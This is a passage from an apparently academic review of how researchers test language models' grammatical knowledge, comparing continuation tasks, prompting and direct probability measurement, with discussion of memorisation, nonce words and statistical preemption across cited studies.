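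Both models produced mostly grammatical continuations when the preamble had one relative clause, but neither could reliably supply the third verb phrase when it had two. The model trained on about a billion words of text did better with one clause, but the performance of the one trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia fell less when the second was added. Both did worse than people, who correctly complete almost 100% of the preambles with one clause and about 40–60% of those with two, according to unpublished figures from Gibson that the paper cites.

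The human results show that failure after an obligatory preamble does not always mean a lack of grammatical knowledge. People who fail on two nested relative clauses still know how relative clauses work, because they succeed with one. Linguists attribute the failures to memory limits, in line with Chomsky's distinction between grammatical and acceptable sentences. The same explanation could apply to the LSTMs, which also handled one clause well. But the experiment cannot rule out that they had learned single relative clauses as a pattern and never learned to put one inside another.

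Futrell and colleagues also lengthened openings like "As the doctor studied the textbook" by adding phrases or relative clauses to the nouns. In the Wikipedia model, the expectation of a main clause weakened as the material after the subject became longer and more complex. The other model was less regular, and extra material after the object strengthened its expectation. A researcher who uses long preambles therefore also needs to test short versions, to see whether the model has learned the requirement at all.

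Later models handle nesting better, though not uniformly. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) covers seven structures that people find hard, including double relative clauses of this kind. On these, scores rose somewhat with model size in the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families but not in Gemma.

### Worked examples in the prompt

If a preamble leaves the model with too much freedom or too little information, the researcher can put complete examples before the preamble. A prompt with two examples is called two-shot, and one with eight is called eight-shot. The best-known use of this method in grammar is Andrew Lampinen's study of nested agreement. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes that study and the work that prompted it.

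In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on sentences with a clause inside the subject. The models were almost perfect on short ones, such as "The keys that the man holds are for his car". When three words separated the inner subject from its verb, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds", the models fell below chance, getting the verb form wrong more than half the time. People generally do better on these sentences, so the result looked like evidence that transformers do not process nested structure as people do.

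Lampinen objected that the comparison was unequal because the people had received instructions and some practice, while the models had received sentences with no indication of the task. He therefore tested the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, giving them two or eight example sentences first. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger one did better than people on almost all the nested structures. With eight examples, both improved significantly. Lampinen pointed out that two examples still contain less information than the instructions in the human experiments.

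Some of the improvement over the earlier results must be due to the models, since even the smaller Chinchilla is several times the size of the largest GPT-2. But the gain between two and eight examples came from the prompt, which was the only thing that changed.

Examples in the prompt may teach the model the pattern that the experiment is supposed to test. Hu and Levy (2023) note in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that such examples allow in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the prompt without itself being changed. Examples also cause priming, in which a structure becomes more likely because it has just occurred.

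Two example sentences are unlikely to teach a model agreement from nothing. They fit many rules, including "match the first noun" and "match the nearest noun", so a model that then applies the right rule to new nouns must already have had some bias towards it. Eight examples can exclude more of the wrong rules, so the objection that the examples themselves teach the rule is stronger there. A researcher can test this objection by using examples that contain no nesting. If these help as much as nested ones, the model only needed to identify the task and could already use the nested structure. A researcher can also give examples of an invented rule, such as making the verb agree with the second noun of the sentence. If the model learns the invented rule just as quickly, its success with the real one is much weaker evidence of prior grammatical knowledge.

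Giving the model examples makes the comparison with people fair, but people who improve over a series of trials may also be learning the pattern during the experiment. Lampinen's argument is therefore best read as a case for testing people and models under equal conditions. It doesn't establish that a model shows the same knowledge with examples as without them.

A prompt can also state the rule. In *Explain-then-Process* (2025), researchers had a language model explain a grammatical rule, then put the explanation in the prompt of the same model or a smaller one. With the explanation, models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, especially small ones, more consistently chose the grammatical sentence of a minimal pair in English, Chinese and Russian. The researchers suggest that the explanation helps the models use knowledge they already have. But when a larger model wrote the explanation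 for a small one, the explanation may equally have supplied that knowledge.

### Asking for the construction in words

The most direct method is to ask for the construction, as in "Complete this sentence with a prepositional dative". A chat assistant will usually respond sensibly to this, and the request can be much more specific. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) gives a model a syntax tree with empty slots for the words, which the model might fill with "There is always a chance". Such precise control was still difficult for large models when the paper appeared. A model that fills in the tree wrongly may still regularly write sentences with that structure.

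Hu and Levy tested how much a written request distorts the result by comparing direct scoring with metalinguistic prompts in four experiments. In direct scoring, the researcher reads off the model's probabilities for "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". With a metalinguistic prompt, the researcher quotes those words, asks which word is most likely to come next, and reads off the probabilities of "are" and "is" after the question. If the model answered the question perfectly, the two sets of probabilities would be identical.

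| Experiment | What the prompt asks | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Word prediction | Which word comes next? | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 openings from news articles |
| 2. Word comparison | Which of two words is more likely to come next? | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "… the interview" |
| 3a. Sentence judgment | Is this a good sentence of English? | 735 minimal pairs, one sentence at a time |
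| 3b. Sentence comparison | Which of these two sentences is better? | The same 735 pairs, both sentences at once |

The news articles dated from March 2023, after the models' training, so the models could not have memorised them. Of the 735 minimal pairs, 390 came from BLiMP and 345 from SyntaxGym, another collection of grammatical tests.

Each experiment used three wordings of the prompt. The simplest was a question followed by the sentence, so the answer came directly after the sentence. The second added "You are a helpful writing assistant" and turned the question into an instruction. The third gave the sentence first, then the question and the word "Answer", which put the most text between the sentence and the model's response. In all cases Hu and Levy measured the probabilities of the possible answers rather than sampling text.

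They tested six models, all now outdated. Three were versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, which Google had trained to fill gaps in text and then to follow instructions. The other three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series: text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had further trained the last two on instructions, and had also trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers.

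The two methods gave different results, and the direct method was nearly always at least as good. In word prediction, the exceptions were the smallest Flan-T5, which did best with the instruction, and the largest, which did fairly well with the most complex question. In word comparison, the exceptions were the two davinci models, which also did fairly well with that question.

Every model that scored above chance did better on the metalinguistic task when the prompt showed both sentences of a minimal pair instead of one at a time. Hu and Levy also measured how closely the two methods agreed from item to item. The correlation was strongest for word prediction with the simplest prompt and generally weakened as the task or the wording moved further from predicting the next word.

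A small follow-up in Mandarin Chinese with text-davinci-003 mostly produced the same results, except in sentence comparison, where the direct method was right on 60% of the pairs and the prompts on 80%. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may be poor at scoring a Chinese sentence with nothing before it, and that the Chinese text in the prompt helped. The advantage of direct measurement may therefore depend on how familiar the bare string is to the model.

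The comparison in experiment 3a also somewhat favoured the direct method. For that method, a model only had to give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than its partner. For the prompts, it had to prefer "Yes" to "No" for the grammatical sentence and "No" to "Yes" for the other. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% for the grammatical sentence and 70% for the other. It distinguishes the two sentences, but it scores only 50% because it favours "Yes" both times. Experiment 3b avoids this problem by having the model choose between the sentences, and the direct method still generally did better in English.

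### Why a failed prompt is weak evidence

To answer a question about a sentence, a model has to interpret the question, find the sentence in the prompt, apply its grammatical knowledge to it, and express the result as an answer such as "1" or "Yes". A failure at any of these steps produces a wrong answer. The model may also favour "Yes", or whichever sentence comes first, regardless of the sentences' content.

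Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a piece of grammatical knowledge if models with that knowledge often fail too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to have the knowledge or lack it, and that a model without it fails 95% of the time. If a model with the knowledge fails a prompted test 60% of the time, a failure raises the probability that the knowledge is missing from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. If a model with the knowledge fails a direct test only 5% of the time, a failure raises that probability to 95%.

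Katzir argued in 2023 that language models are poor theories of human linguistic knowledge, based partly on ChatGPT's answers about which of two sentences was better formed. Dentella and colleagues drew similarly negative conclusions from prompting GPT-3. Hu and Levy take no position on the theoretical question but hold that failures of this kind cannot settle it. Researchers still disagree about whether it is right to ask models for grammaticality judgments at all.

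Katzir also denied that a language model can have knowledge that does not show in its behaviour. A person who makes an agreement error can often correct it with more time, he argued, but more time does not help a model, because its output follows directly from its design, its training and the text before it. Hu and Levy reply that one can still distinguish a model's competence, which would correspond to the probabilities it assigns to sentences, from its performance, which would correspond to how it responds to questions. Katzir's point about time is weaker now that reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, since the extra text can change the answer.

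### Task demands and smaller models

Developmental psychologists have long had the same problem with children, who may fail a test because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Psychologists call such obstacles task demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether these demands hurt weaker models more than stronger ones, as they hurt younger children more than older ones.

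They tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two of the tests compared prompting with measuring probabilities directly. In one, the models predicted the last word of a passage, and in the other they chose between the sentences of minimal pairs, including 650 pairs from BLiMP. The other two tests compared free production with forced choice, where the researcher measures the probabilities of answers written in advance. Those two tests used number puzzles and trick questions rather than grammar.

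Hu and Frank call the difference between the easier and the harder version the demand gap. When the result is an accuracy p, they measure the gap in log odds:

demand gap = log[p_low / (1 − p_low)] − log[p_high / (1 − p_high)]

Here p_low is the accuracy with low demands and p_high the accuracy with high demands. Suppose a small model scores 80% with probabilities and 55% with a prompt. Its gap is about 1.2, using natural logarithms. A large model that scores 90% and 85% would have a gap of about 0.5. For word prediction, the gap was the difference in log probability instead.

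In three of the four tests, all except the trick questions, the gap became significantly smaller as the models grew. For grammaticality, the result was only just significant (p = .046), and two model families, Pythia and OLMo, showed hardly any change with size. Models in both families, even the largest, scored close to chance with the prompt.

Hu and Frank also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten stages of its training. It succeeded earlier on the number puzzles and on word prediction when tested with the less demanding method. Someone who tested this model only with prompts would have concluded that these abilities emerged later than they did.

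For continuation tasks, the comparison between production and forced choice matters most, because a model can avoid the target construction only in free production. Hu and Frank did not make this comparison for grammar, so their results on production and forced choice apply to grammar only by analogy. Forced choice also has weaknesses, since the answers the researcher writes may differ in content or frequency.

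### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared direct probabilities with eight prompts in 21 open models of up to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 minimal pairs from BLiMP and from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better with direct probabilities, as in the earlier studies, but larger models, starting at 70 billion, did better with prompts.

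Prompts are therefore not always the harder test. But the two methods agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. If each method were right on 85% of the pairs, they would agree on about 81% of them, compared with 75% by chance, and only about a third of the pairs that one method got wrong would also be wrong under the other. So a failed prompt is weak evidence of what even a large model's probabilities will show for that sentence.

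Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities in particular, and found no evidence that they do. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, such as one that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Prompting a model therefore provides real information about language, but no privileged access to that model.

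Small models can still do badly when prompted. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested Gemma-4-E4B on new versions of the BLiMP sentence pairs. On the versions with common words, the model assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability 78.3% of the time. When asked whether each sentence was acceptable, it favored the grammatical one only 56.4% of the time. A general tendency to answer "Yes" cannot explain this gap, because the researchers scored the answers by which sentence in the pair made "Yes" more likely.

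For some questions, prompts work better than direct probabilities or are the only option. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models draw inferences such as "not all" from "some", and nearly all models scored lower with direct probabilities than with prompts. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* points out that direct probabilities cannot show whether "he" refers to John or to Bill, because the model assigns "he" the same single probability under both readings.

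Instruction tuning can help or hurt grammatical continuations, depending on the task. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-3 on two tasks. In the first, which required a choice between "a" and "an", the base models did slightly better because they used "an" more often where it was needed. The second required a choice between "is" and "are" based on a number that the model had to work out. Both versions used "are" reliably, but only the instruction-tuned models became reliable with "is" as model size increased. Arithmetic did not cause the base models' errors, but this was clear only from checking the number as well as the verb, since they gave the correct number even after the wrong verb.

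The format of the test can also put instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models on unfinished passages, presented in the same form to all of them. Because this might be unfair to the 21 instruction-tuned models, which had been trained to answer requests, the study tested those models again with questions in each model's own chat format. A continuation study that includes chat assistants needs a similar check.

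Avoidance may be much more extreme in instruction-tuned models than in base models. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose the first option in all 200 attempts. They then compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on five tasks of this type. The total variation distance between the requested and actual proportions (0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap) averaged .19 to .20 for the base models and .34 to .54 for the instruction-tuned ones.

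These were requests for random choices, so the figures may not carry over to grammar. But if an assistant behaves similarly with constructions, it could use the prepositional dative in 200 out of 200 continuations even though it has learned both datives. Raising the temperature might not help. For some of the tasks, Jang and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to produce the requested proportions, but the highest available setting was 2.

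A model that can reason before it continues "The more she practised," may recall the rule for comparative correlatives, draft a sentence and correct it. Its final continuation then depends on explicit knowledge as well as the implicit knowledge that a continuation task is meant to measure. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* tested the same models with reasoning on and off, and at least one did much better on garden-path sentences with it on. If a model understood the request, failing with reasoning is stronger evidence that it doesn't know the construction than failing without it.

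### Access to token probabilities

Direct measurement requires access to token probabilities, which companies have restricted. In 2023, OpenAI removed access to log probabilities for arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and its chat models provided no token probabilities at the time. In 2025, Song and colleagues still described token probabilities as inaccessible for most commercial models, and Microsoft's documentation lists them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes prompting as useful when probabilities are unavailable, but notes that it adds the assumption that the model can give judgments about sentences.

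Researchers can see some of the token probabilities of certain closed models. In 2026, Jang and colleagues obtained the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4o. A researcher can use such a list to compare "are" and "is" if both are on it. If only "are" is listed, the researcher knows that "is" is less likely than the twentieth token, but not by how much. The list also doesn't give the probability of a whole sentence that the researcher has written, because it covers only text that the model produces. Open-weight models remain the dependable choice for that, since anyone who runs one can read the probability of every token in any string.

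## Does a correct continuation show that the model knows the rule?

A correct continuation is weak evidence that a model knows a rule when the model has picked the words itself. Suppose a model makes "be" and "have" agree with any subject but often gets "exist" and "swim" wrong. After "The keys to the cabinet" it will nearly always write "are" or "have", so its sentences will look almost perfect. A researcher who reads only those sentences will overestimate its command of agreement. The fluency confound is that fluent text can come either from a general rule or from staying with combinations the writer handles well.

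### Likely behaviour and systematicity

In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) distinguish a model's likely behaviour from its systematicity. Likely behaviour is how often the verbs the model would write have the right form. Systematicity is how well it inflects any verb in the same position, including verbs it would hardly ever choose.

The usual agreement test measures neither, because researchers pick a few verbs for it by hand. For a preamble c and a verb ℓ, let ℓ₊ be the correct form and ℓ₋ the incorrect one. The usual test gives a point if P(ℓ₊ | c) is greater than P(ℓ₋ | c). Newman and colleagues replace the few verbs with a long list L and calculate two scores:

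systematicity = share of the verbs in L for which P(ℓ₊ | c) > P(ℓ₋ | c)

likely behaviour = Σ P(ℓ₊ | c) / Σ [P(ℓ₊ | c) + P(ℓ₋ | c)], with both sums over all verbs in L

The measure of systematicity weights every verb equally, while the measure of likely behaviour weights each verb by the probability the model gives it.

Their toy example uses the preamble "The keys to the cabinet" and allows only two verbs, "be" and "exist". The model correctly gives "are" a higher probability than "is", but wrongly gives "exists" a higher probability than "exist". It would score 1.0 on a test that used only "be". Its systematicity is 0.5, because it gets one of the two verbs right. Its likely behaviour is 0.7, the total probability of the correct forms "are" and "exist". For instance, probabilities of 0.60 for "are", 0.05 for "is", 0.25 for "exists" and 0.10 for "exist" would produce these scores.

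The same model would look better if it used the verb "exist" less, even if it had learned nothing. With probabilities of 0.93 for "are", 0.02 for "is", 0.04 for "exists" and 0.01 for "exist", its likely behaviour rises to 0.94, but its systematicity is still 0.5. Counting correct verbs in sampled continuations estimates only likely behaviour. To measure systematicity, a researcher has to score the verbs directly, because most of them would rarely appear in a sample.

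### Results for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Newman and colleagues collected 3,562 English verbs and tested GPT-2, RoBERTa and two versions of BERT, one that distinguishes capital letters ("cased") and one that does not. They kept only verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens, which left between 980 and 1,265 verbs per model. GPT-2 continued a preamble, while BERT and RoBERTa filled a gap in a complete sentence. Two of the sentence types were agreement inside a sentential complement ("The lawyers said the defendant …") and agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The keys to the cabinet …"):

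| Sentence type | Model | Likely behaviour | Systematicity | Hand-picked verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentential complement | GPT-2 | .96 | .65 | .89 |
| | RoBERTa | .92 | .67 | .88 |
| | BERT cased | .92 | .67 | .89 |
| | BERT uncased | .92 | .60 | .86 |
| Prepositional phrase | GPT-2 | .84 | .76 | .96 |
| | RoBERTa | .87 | .83 | .89 |
| | BERT cased | .91 | .83 | .93 |
| | BERT uncased | .83 | .75 | .85 |

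Inside a sentential complement, GPT-2 scored .96 for likely behaviour, which adds up probabilities, and .65 for systematicity, which counts verbs. These are different scales, so the difference between the scores has no direct meaning. Incorrect forms received only 4% of the probability. A verb counts as wrong when its incorrect form has at least half of that verb's probability, so the 35% of verbs that GPT-2 got wrong had at most about 8% of the probability between them and would rarely appear in sampled text.

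The score for hand-picked verbs is on the same scale as systematicity, so GPT-2's .89 shows that a few common verbs made it look much more systematic than it was. Hand-picked verbs can also make a model look less grammatical than the text it would generate. After "The senators that the skater", BERT lost a point for giving "like" a higher probability than "likes", although it correctly inflected the verbs it assigned the highest probability there, "meets", "encounters" and "sees".

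Newman and colleagues also compared likely and unlikely verbs directly. When a relative clause separated the verb from its subject, as in "The senators that the skater likes …", the correct form had 91% of BERT's probability overall and 97% among the top 60% of the model's distribution. Nucleus sampling, a common decoding method, makes the same kind of cut, so it makes a model's grammar look better. Among verbs in the bottom 0.001% of the distribution, systematicity fell below 80%. These extreme groups often contained few usable verbs, so the figures are rough.

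The paper acknowledges a confound for left-to-right models such as GPT-2. After "The officer", the word "experience" is an error if it is a plural verb, but the model may be predicting it as a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". BERT and RoBERTa can rule this out because they have access to the rest of the sentence. The problem arises when the verb directly follows its subject, as it does in a sentential complement, so GPT-2's .65 may be too low. However, the confound is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because BERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same gap and GPT-2 scored .86 on simple sentences, where the same confusion is possible.

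Later researchers have removed such verbs from their tests. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out words that are likely to be nouns and verbs with a form longer than one token. This makes the comparison cleaner but favours common verbs. The paper describes the singular and plural forms of hundreds of common verbs as arbitrary pairs that a model has to memorise, much as English speakers memorise "is" and "are". A test restricted to these verbs gives little evidence about how a model handles verbs whose forms it has not memorised.

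Agreement may be uneven because models learn particular subjects and verbs together. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) varied how predictable these pairings were in the training data. When the pairings were highly predictable, models appeared to learn the pairs themselves and generalised poorly to subjects and verbs that had never occurred together. Some predictability may still help models recognise which noun in a sentence belongs with the verb.

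### Memorised phrases

A model can also produce a correct continuation by copying it from its training data. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" appears in many linguistics papers, so a recent model was probably trained on the whole sentence. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) point out in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* that we cannot tell from the text alone whether a model constructed it or copied it.

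They therefore compared generated text with the training data of GPT-2 and of three smaller models trained on Wikipedia. The baseline was what human authors had written after the same prompts. In the Wikipedia material, 6% of the two-word sequences in the human text did not appear in the training data, compared with 2% to 3% in the models' text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 31% for the human text and 17% to 22% for the models' text. Over longer stretches, the models' text was at least as novel as the human text. About three quarters of the sentences from the Wikipedia models had an overall grammatical structure that no training sentence had, almost the same share as in the human text. But GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words from its training data.

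The balance may be different in larger models. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) compared text generated by Pythia models with the models' training data, about 334 billion tokens. Their baseline was human text written after that data was collected. For the 12-billion-parameter model, 8% of two-token sequences were new, meaning absent from the training data, compared with 5% in human text. But 93% of ten-token sequences were new, compared with 98% in human text. Larger models copied more, and so did models with restricted decoding. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of the ten-token sequences were new. Lowering the temperature to get cleaner continuations may therefore also produce more copied ones.

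Checking for copied words is not enough if a model can reuse a memorised pattern with different words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, searched for repeated sequences of parts of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same sequence, although their only shared word is "a". Of the repeated sequences in model text, 76% also appeared in the training data, compared with 35% of those in human text. The models therefore relied heavily on familiar patterns, but they may also have learned rules, since a speaker who follows the rules of English will also produce many common sequences of articles, adjectives and nouns.

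Many companies do not publish their training data, so researchers also need a test that works without it. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026) adapts one from research on children, who might have learned "the bathroom" and "a bath" as whole phrases. The test measures overlap, the share of nouns a speaker uses with both "the" and "a". Memorisation can lower overlap, but so can nouns that occur only once, because they cannot appear with both articles. The researchers therefore calculate the overlap expected from someone who combines articles and nouns freely, given how often nouns occur and how strongly they tend to favour one article. Twelve children aged two to three had an average overlap of .251, close to the expected .242.

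For the children, this is a measure of production. For the models, it is a scored choice at the places where the children had said "the" or "a". Each model received the earlier dialogue, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two articles with the noun already in place. If a noun occurs k times and the model gives "the" a probability of pᵢ at the i-th place, the chance that the noun appears with both articles is

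1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

This is always zero for a noun that occurs once, and about .41 for a noun that occurs five times with a .9 probability of "the" each time.

Thirty of the 45 models passed the overlap test. But a model could pass by choosing articles almost at random, so Vázquez Martínez and Yang added a test of meaning. They measured how often a speaker switches between "the" and "a" when replying to someone who has just used the same noun. Adults switched about 22% of the time, while two of the small models that had passed the overlap test switched about 43%. Only two models, RoBERTa and a variant of BERT, passed both tests, and both had more training data than a young child hears.

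Failing the overlap test does not always suggest memorisation. GPT-2 failed because its overlap was .349, above the predicted value of .305, so it varied its articles more than expected under free combination. Passing is also limited evidence, because it means only that the researchers found no significant difference across twelve children's recordings.

### Nonce words as a control

A nonce word, as in Berko's wug test, prevents a model from copying the word's own forms, but only if the word is new to the model. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-2's training data contained the wrong regular form, such as "becomed", of every one of the 92 basic irregular verbs of English. The data also contained nonsense words like those in earlier experiments.

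Researchers often make a nonce word by changing a real one. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) changed the first consonant of real words in each language and balanced the new words for length and grammatical gender. The new words fit the sound patterns of the language, but a model might still inflect them by analogy with similar real words instead of by rule. McCoy and colleagues saw signs of both rules and analogy in GPT-2. It formed the plural "LHAWs" from "LHAW", a word in its preamble but not in its training data, which suggests that it used a rule for adding "-s". After a preamble containing "torero", the Spanish word for a bullfighter, it wrote "tearingros". No English rule produces that form, so GPT-2 had probably replaced "tore" with another form of "tear".

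GPT-2 also invented words, and 94% of them fit the grammar of their sentences, compared with 97% of the new words in human text. In one of the more impressive examples, a plural verb agrees with "Huamangas" despite several singular nouns between them. But GPT-2 chose both the invented words and the sentences around them, so the 94% measures what it is likely to write. The fluency confound therefore applies to nonce words too, unless the researcher chooses the word and its position.

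*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used this control in a true continuation task. English speakers choose "a" or "an" by the first sound of the next word. The researchers gave three models a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", with an invented token as the noun, and had them continue the English translation after "I saw". Models represent each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers built 500 embeddings resembling those of real words, then changed only the component related to the first sound. This strongly shifted the probabilities of "a" and "an" in all three models. The models could not have memorised an article for these tokens, because the tokens had never occurred in training.

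A failure with new words is harder to interpret. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced words in tests of how well models combine familiar parts in new ways. Pretrained models scored much lower when the new words were absent from their pretraining data, but models without pretraining did not get worse. The pretrained models' original scores may therefore have benefited from familiar words, or the models may have been able to apply the pattern but had no useful representation of the new words.

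### Extending a construction and avoiding one

Knowing a construction includes knowing which words it excludes. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" but usually not "the asleep cat", although the meaning is clear. One explanation is statistical preemption, in which people repeatedly hear "the cat that was asleep" where "the asleep cat" would have worked, and conclude that speakers do not use the shorter form. The opposite process is coercion, in which a construction gives a word a new meaning, as when "the bottle" in "drink the bottle" means its contents.

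Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, tested models with both real and nonce words. Each test gave the model two ready-made options, so none was a continuation task. Most of the chat models had to choose between A and B. For a base version of Llama and for Qwen3-32B, the researchers compared the surprisal of the two options instead. They scored GPT-4o-mini by both its choice and the log probabilities of its answers.

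In the coercion test, four sentences showed that a "glempkit" was a container or that a "tropmir" was a substance. The options then ended with "he sipped the glempkit" and "he chipped the tropmir". Two human annotators preferred the sentence in which a container stood for its contents 94% of the time. Qwen3-32B did so 85% of the time, GPT-5.4 75% and the base Llama 65%. The other four models scored between 49% and 60%, which could be the result of guessing on 60 items. There is therefore good evidence for only some of the models, mainly the larger ones, that they extend constructions to new words. The options also differ in their nonce words and verbs, so they are not minimal pairs.

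For preemption, the researchers compared "The asneld cat purred" with "The cat that was asneld purred". They did the same with a control adjective that does not start with "a", such as "blelming". The gap is how often an a-adjective goes before the noun, minus the same figure for the controls, so a negative gap shows the restriction that people have:

| | Method | Gap with real words | Gap with nonce words |
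|---|---|---|---|
| People | Production | −58 | −26 |
| GPT-5.4 | Forced choice | −72.5 | +10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Forced choice | −55 | −5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Forced choice | −35 | +12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Forced choice | −67.5 | −7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Forced choice | −27.5 | −7.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Surprisal | 0 | +45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | Surprisal | −5 | +55 |

With real words, all the chat models that made a forced choice avoided "the asleep cat". The two models scored by surprisal showed gaps near zero because of the scoring method, since both gave nearly every sentence of the type "the cat that was …" the lower surprisal, whatever the adjective. The size of the difference still showed the restriction. Putting an a-adjective before the noun raised surprisal by about 4 bits more than putting a control adjective there.

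With nonce words, no model had a gap like the one in people. Yet the models that Bonial and colleagues asked to classify these words, including GPT-5.4, were right 90% to 100% of the time. These models could recognise the category without applying its restriction. Linguists usually find the reverse in people, who follow rules they cannot state.

The comparison with people is imperfect because the human figures come from an earlier experiment in which people produced sentences, while the chat models judged which of two sentences sounded more natural. Bonial and colleagues acknowledge this and compare only the direction and size of the gaps. With 40 items per condition, each gap also has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the small negative gaps of the two smallest chat models are consistent with either a human-sized restriction or no restriction. A control like "blelming" looks like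 a verb form after "was", which might explain part of the large positive gaps in the surprisal scores. Free continuations could show whether chat models also put words like "asneld" before nouns when they write.

A third test used datives. Four sentences introduced a nonce verb that meant either giving or selling something, or moving it along, like "pull". English speakers use "pull" in the prepositional dative ("pull the box to me") but avoid it in the double-object dative ("pull me the box"). GPT-4o-mini chose the double-object dative for 35% of the new verbs of giving and 12.5% of the new verbs of motion, and GPT-5.4 for 32.5% and 20%. The other models hardly distinguished the two groups. The verbs' meaning may make this restriction easier to extend to new words than the one on "asleep", since pulling something does not by itself transfer ownership.

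Other researchers have claimed that models do learn by preemption. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared sentences like "donated the library the books" with "donated the books to the library" in 14 base models. For verbs that strongly favour one dative, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the unusual version 2.41 bits more surprisal per word, compared with 0.33 bits for verbs that allow both. The differences closely followed people's preferences. Further training on altered text changed the differences as preemption predicts.

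Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, object to measuring preemption as the difference in surprisal between an unusual sentence and its normal version. Suppose that "donated the library the books" has a surprisal of 9 bits per word and the normal version has 6. If more training on the normal version lowers its surprisal to 4, the difference grows from 3 to 5, although the unusual sentence is as probable as before.

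Wang and colleagues instead measured only the probability of the wrong sentence, such as "she laughed him". They trained small models on conversations with children, with or without sentences like "she made him laugh". If those sentences teach a learner to avoid "she laughed him", removing them should make it more probable. In most cases it became less probable. The models had apparently learned that the two patterns go together, because verbs like "boil" occur in both. The researchers found a weak effect in the predicted direction only when they removed such sentences for all verbs.

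These results are compatible with those of Bonial and colleagues. Models avoid many wrong combinations of familiar words, but that does not show that they have a restriction they can apply to new words. Wang and colleagues trained only one kind of small model, so a larger model might still learn by preemption.

### Constructions that only the test finds

A test for a construction can also give a positive result when the construction does not exist. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, invented names such as "the Reverted Focus construction" and "the Pristine Exemplar construction". They gave GPT-4 a name, an example and six sentences that all had the same construction, such as the passive, and asked it to pick out the three that had the named construction. GPT-4 nearly always picked three, and its groupings were 90% to 95% consistent across different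 names and examples.

Dunn and Eida compared the groups and found no grammatical difference between them. GPT-4 had separated "All tropical cyclones are driven by high heat content waters" from "Pressure for change is driven by the wish of women", although both are passives with "driven by". A linguist who believed in the Reverted Focus construction could still have taken this grouping as confirmation. The test design has a confirmation bias, because a result can support the expected construction or count against the model, but cannot show that the construction does not exist.

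Their other test used embeddings from a Pythia model. A program divided the sentences of each construction into two groups by their embeddings, and a classifier learned to tell the groups apart. It scored between .93 and .99, higher than for most real constructions. This demonstrates the bias well but is poor evidence that Pythia had learned extra constructions. The groups came from the same embeddings that the classifier used, so almost any set of sentences would have given a high score. It is also hard to judge how consistently GPT-4 sorted, because Dunn and Eida do not report how consistent random choices would have been.

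Neither test uses continuations, but a researcher could make the same mistake with them. Suppose the researcher samples continuations of one preamble and asks a chat assistant to find those with a new construction. The assistant may sort them consistently even if the category exists only in the researcher's instructions.

### What a convincing positive result needs

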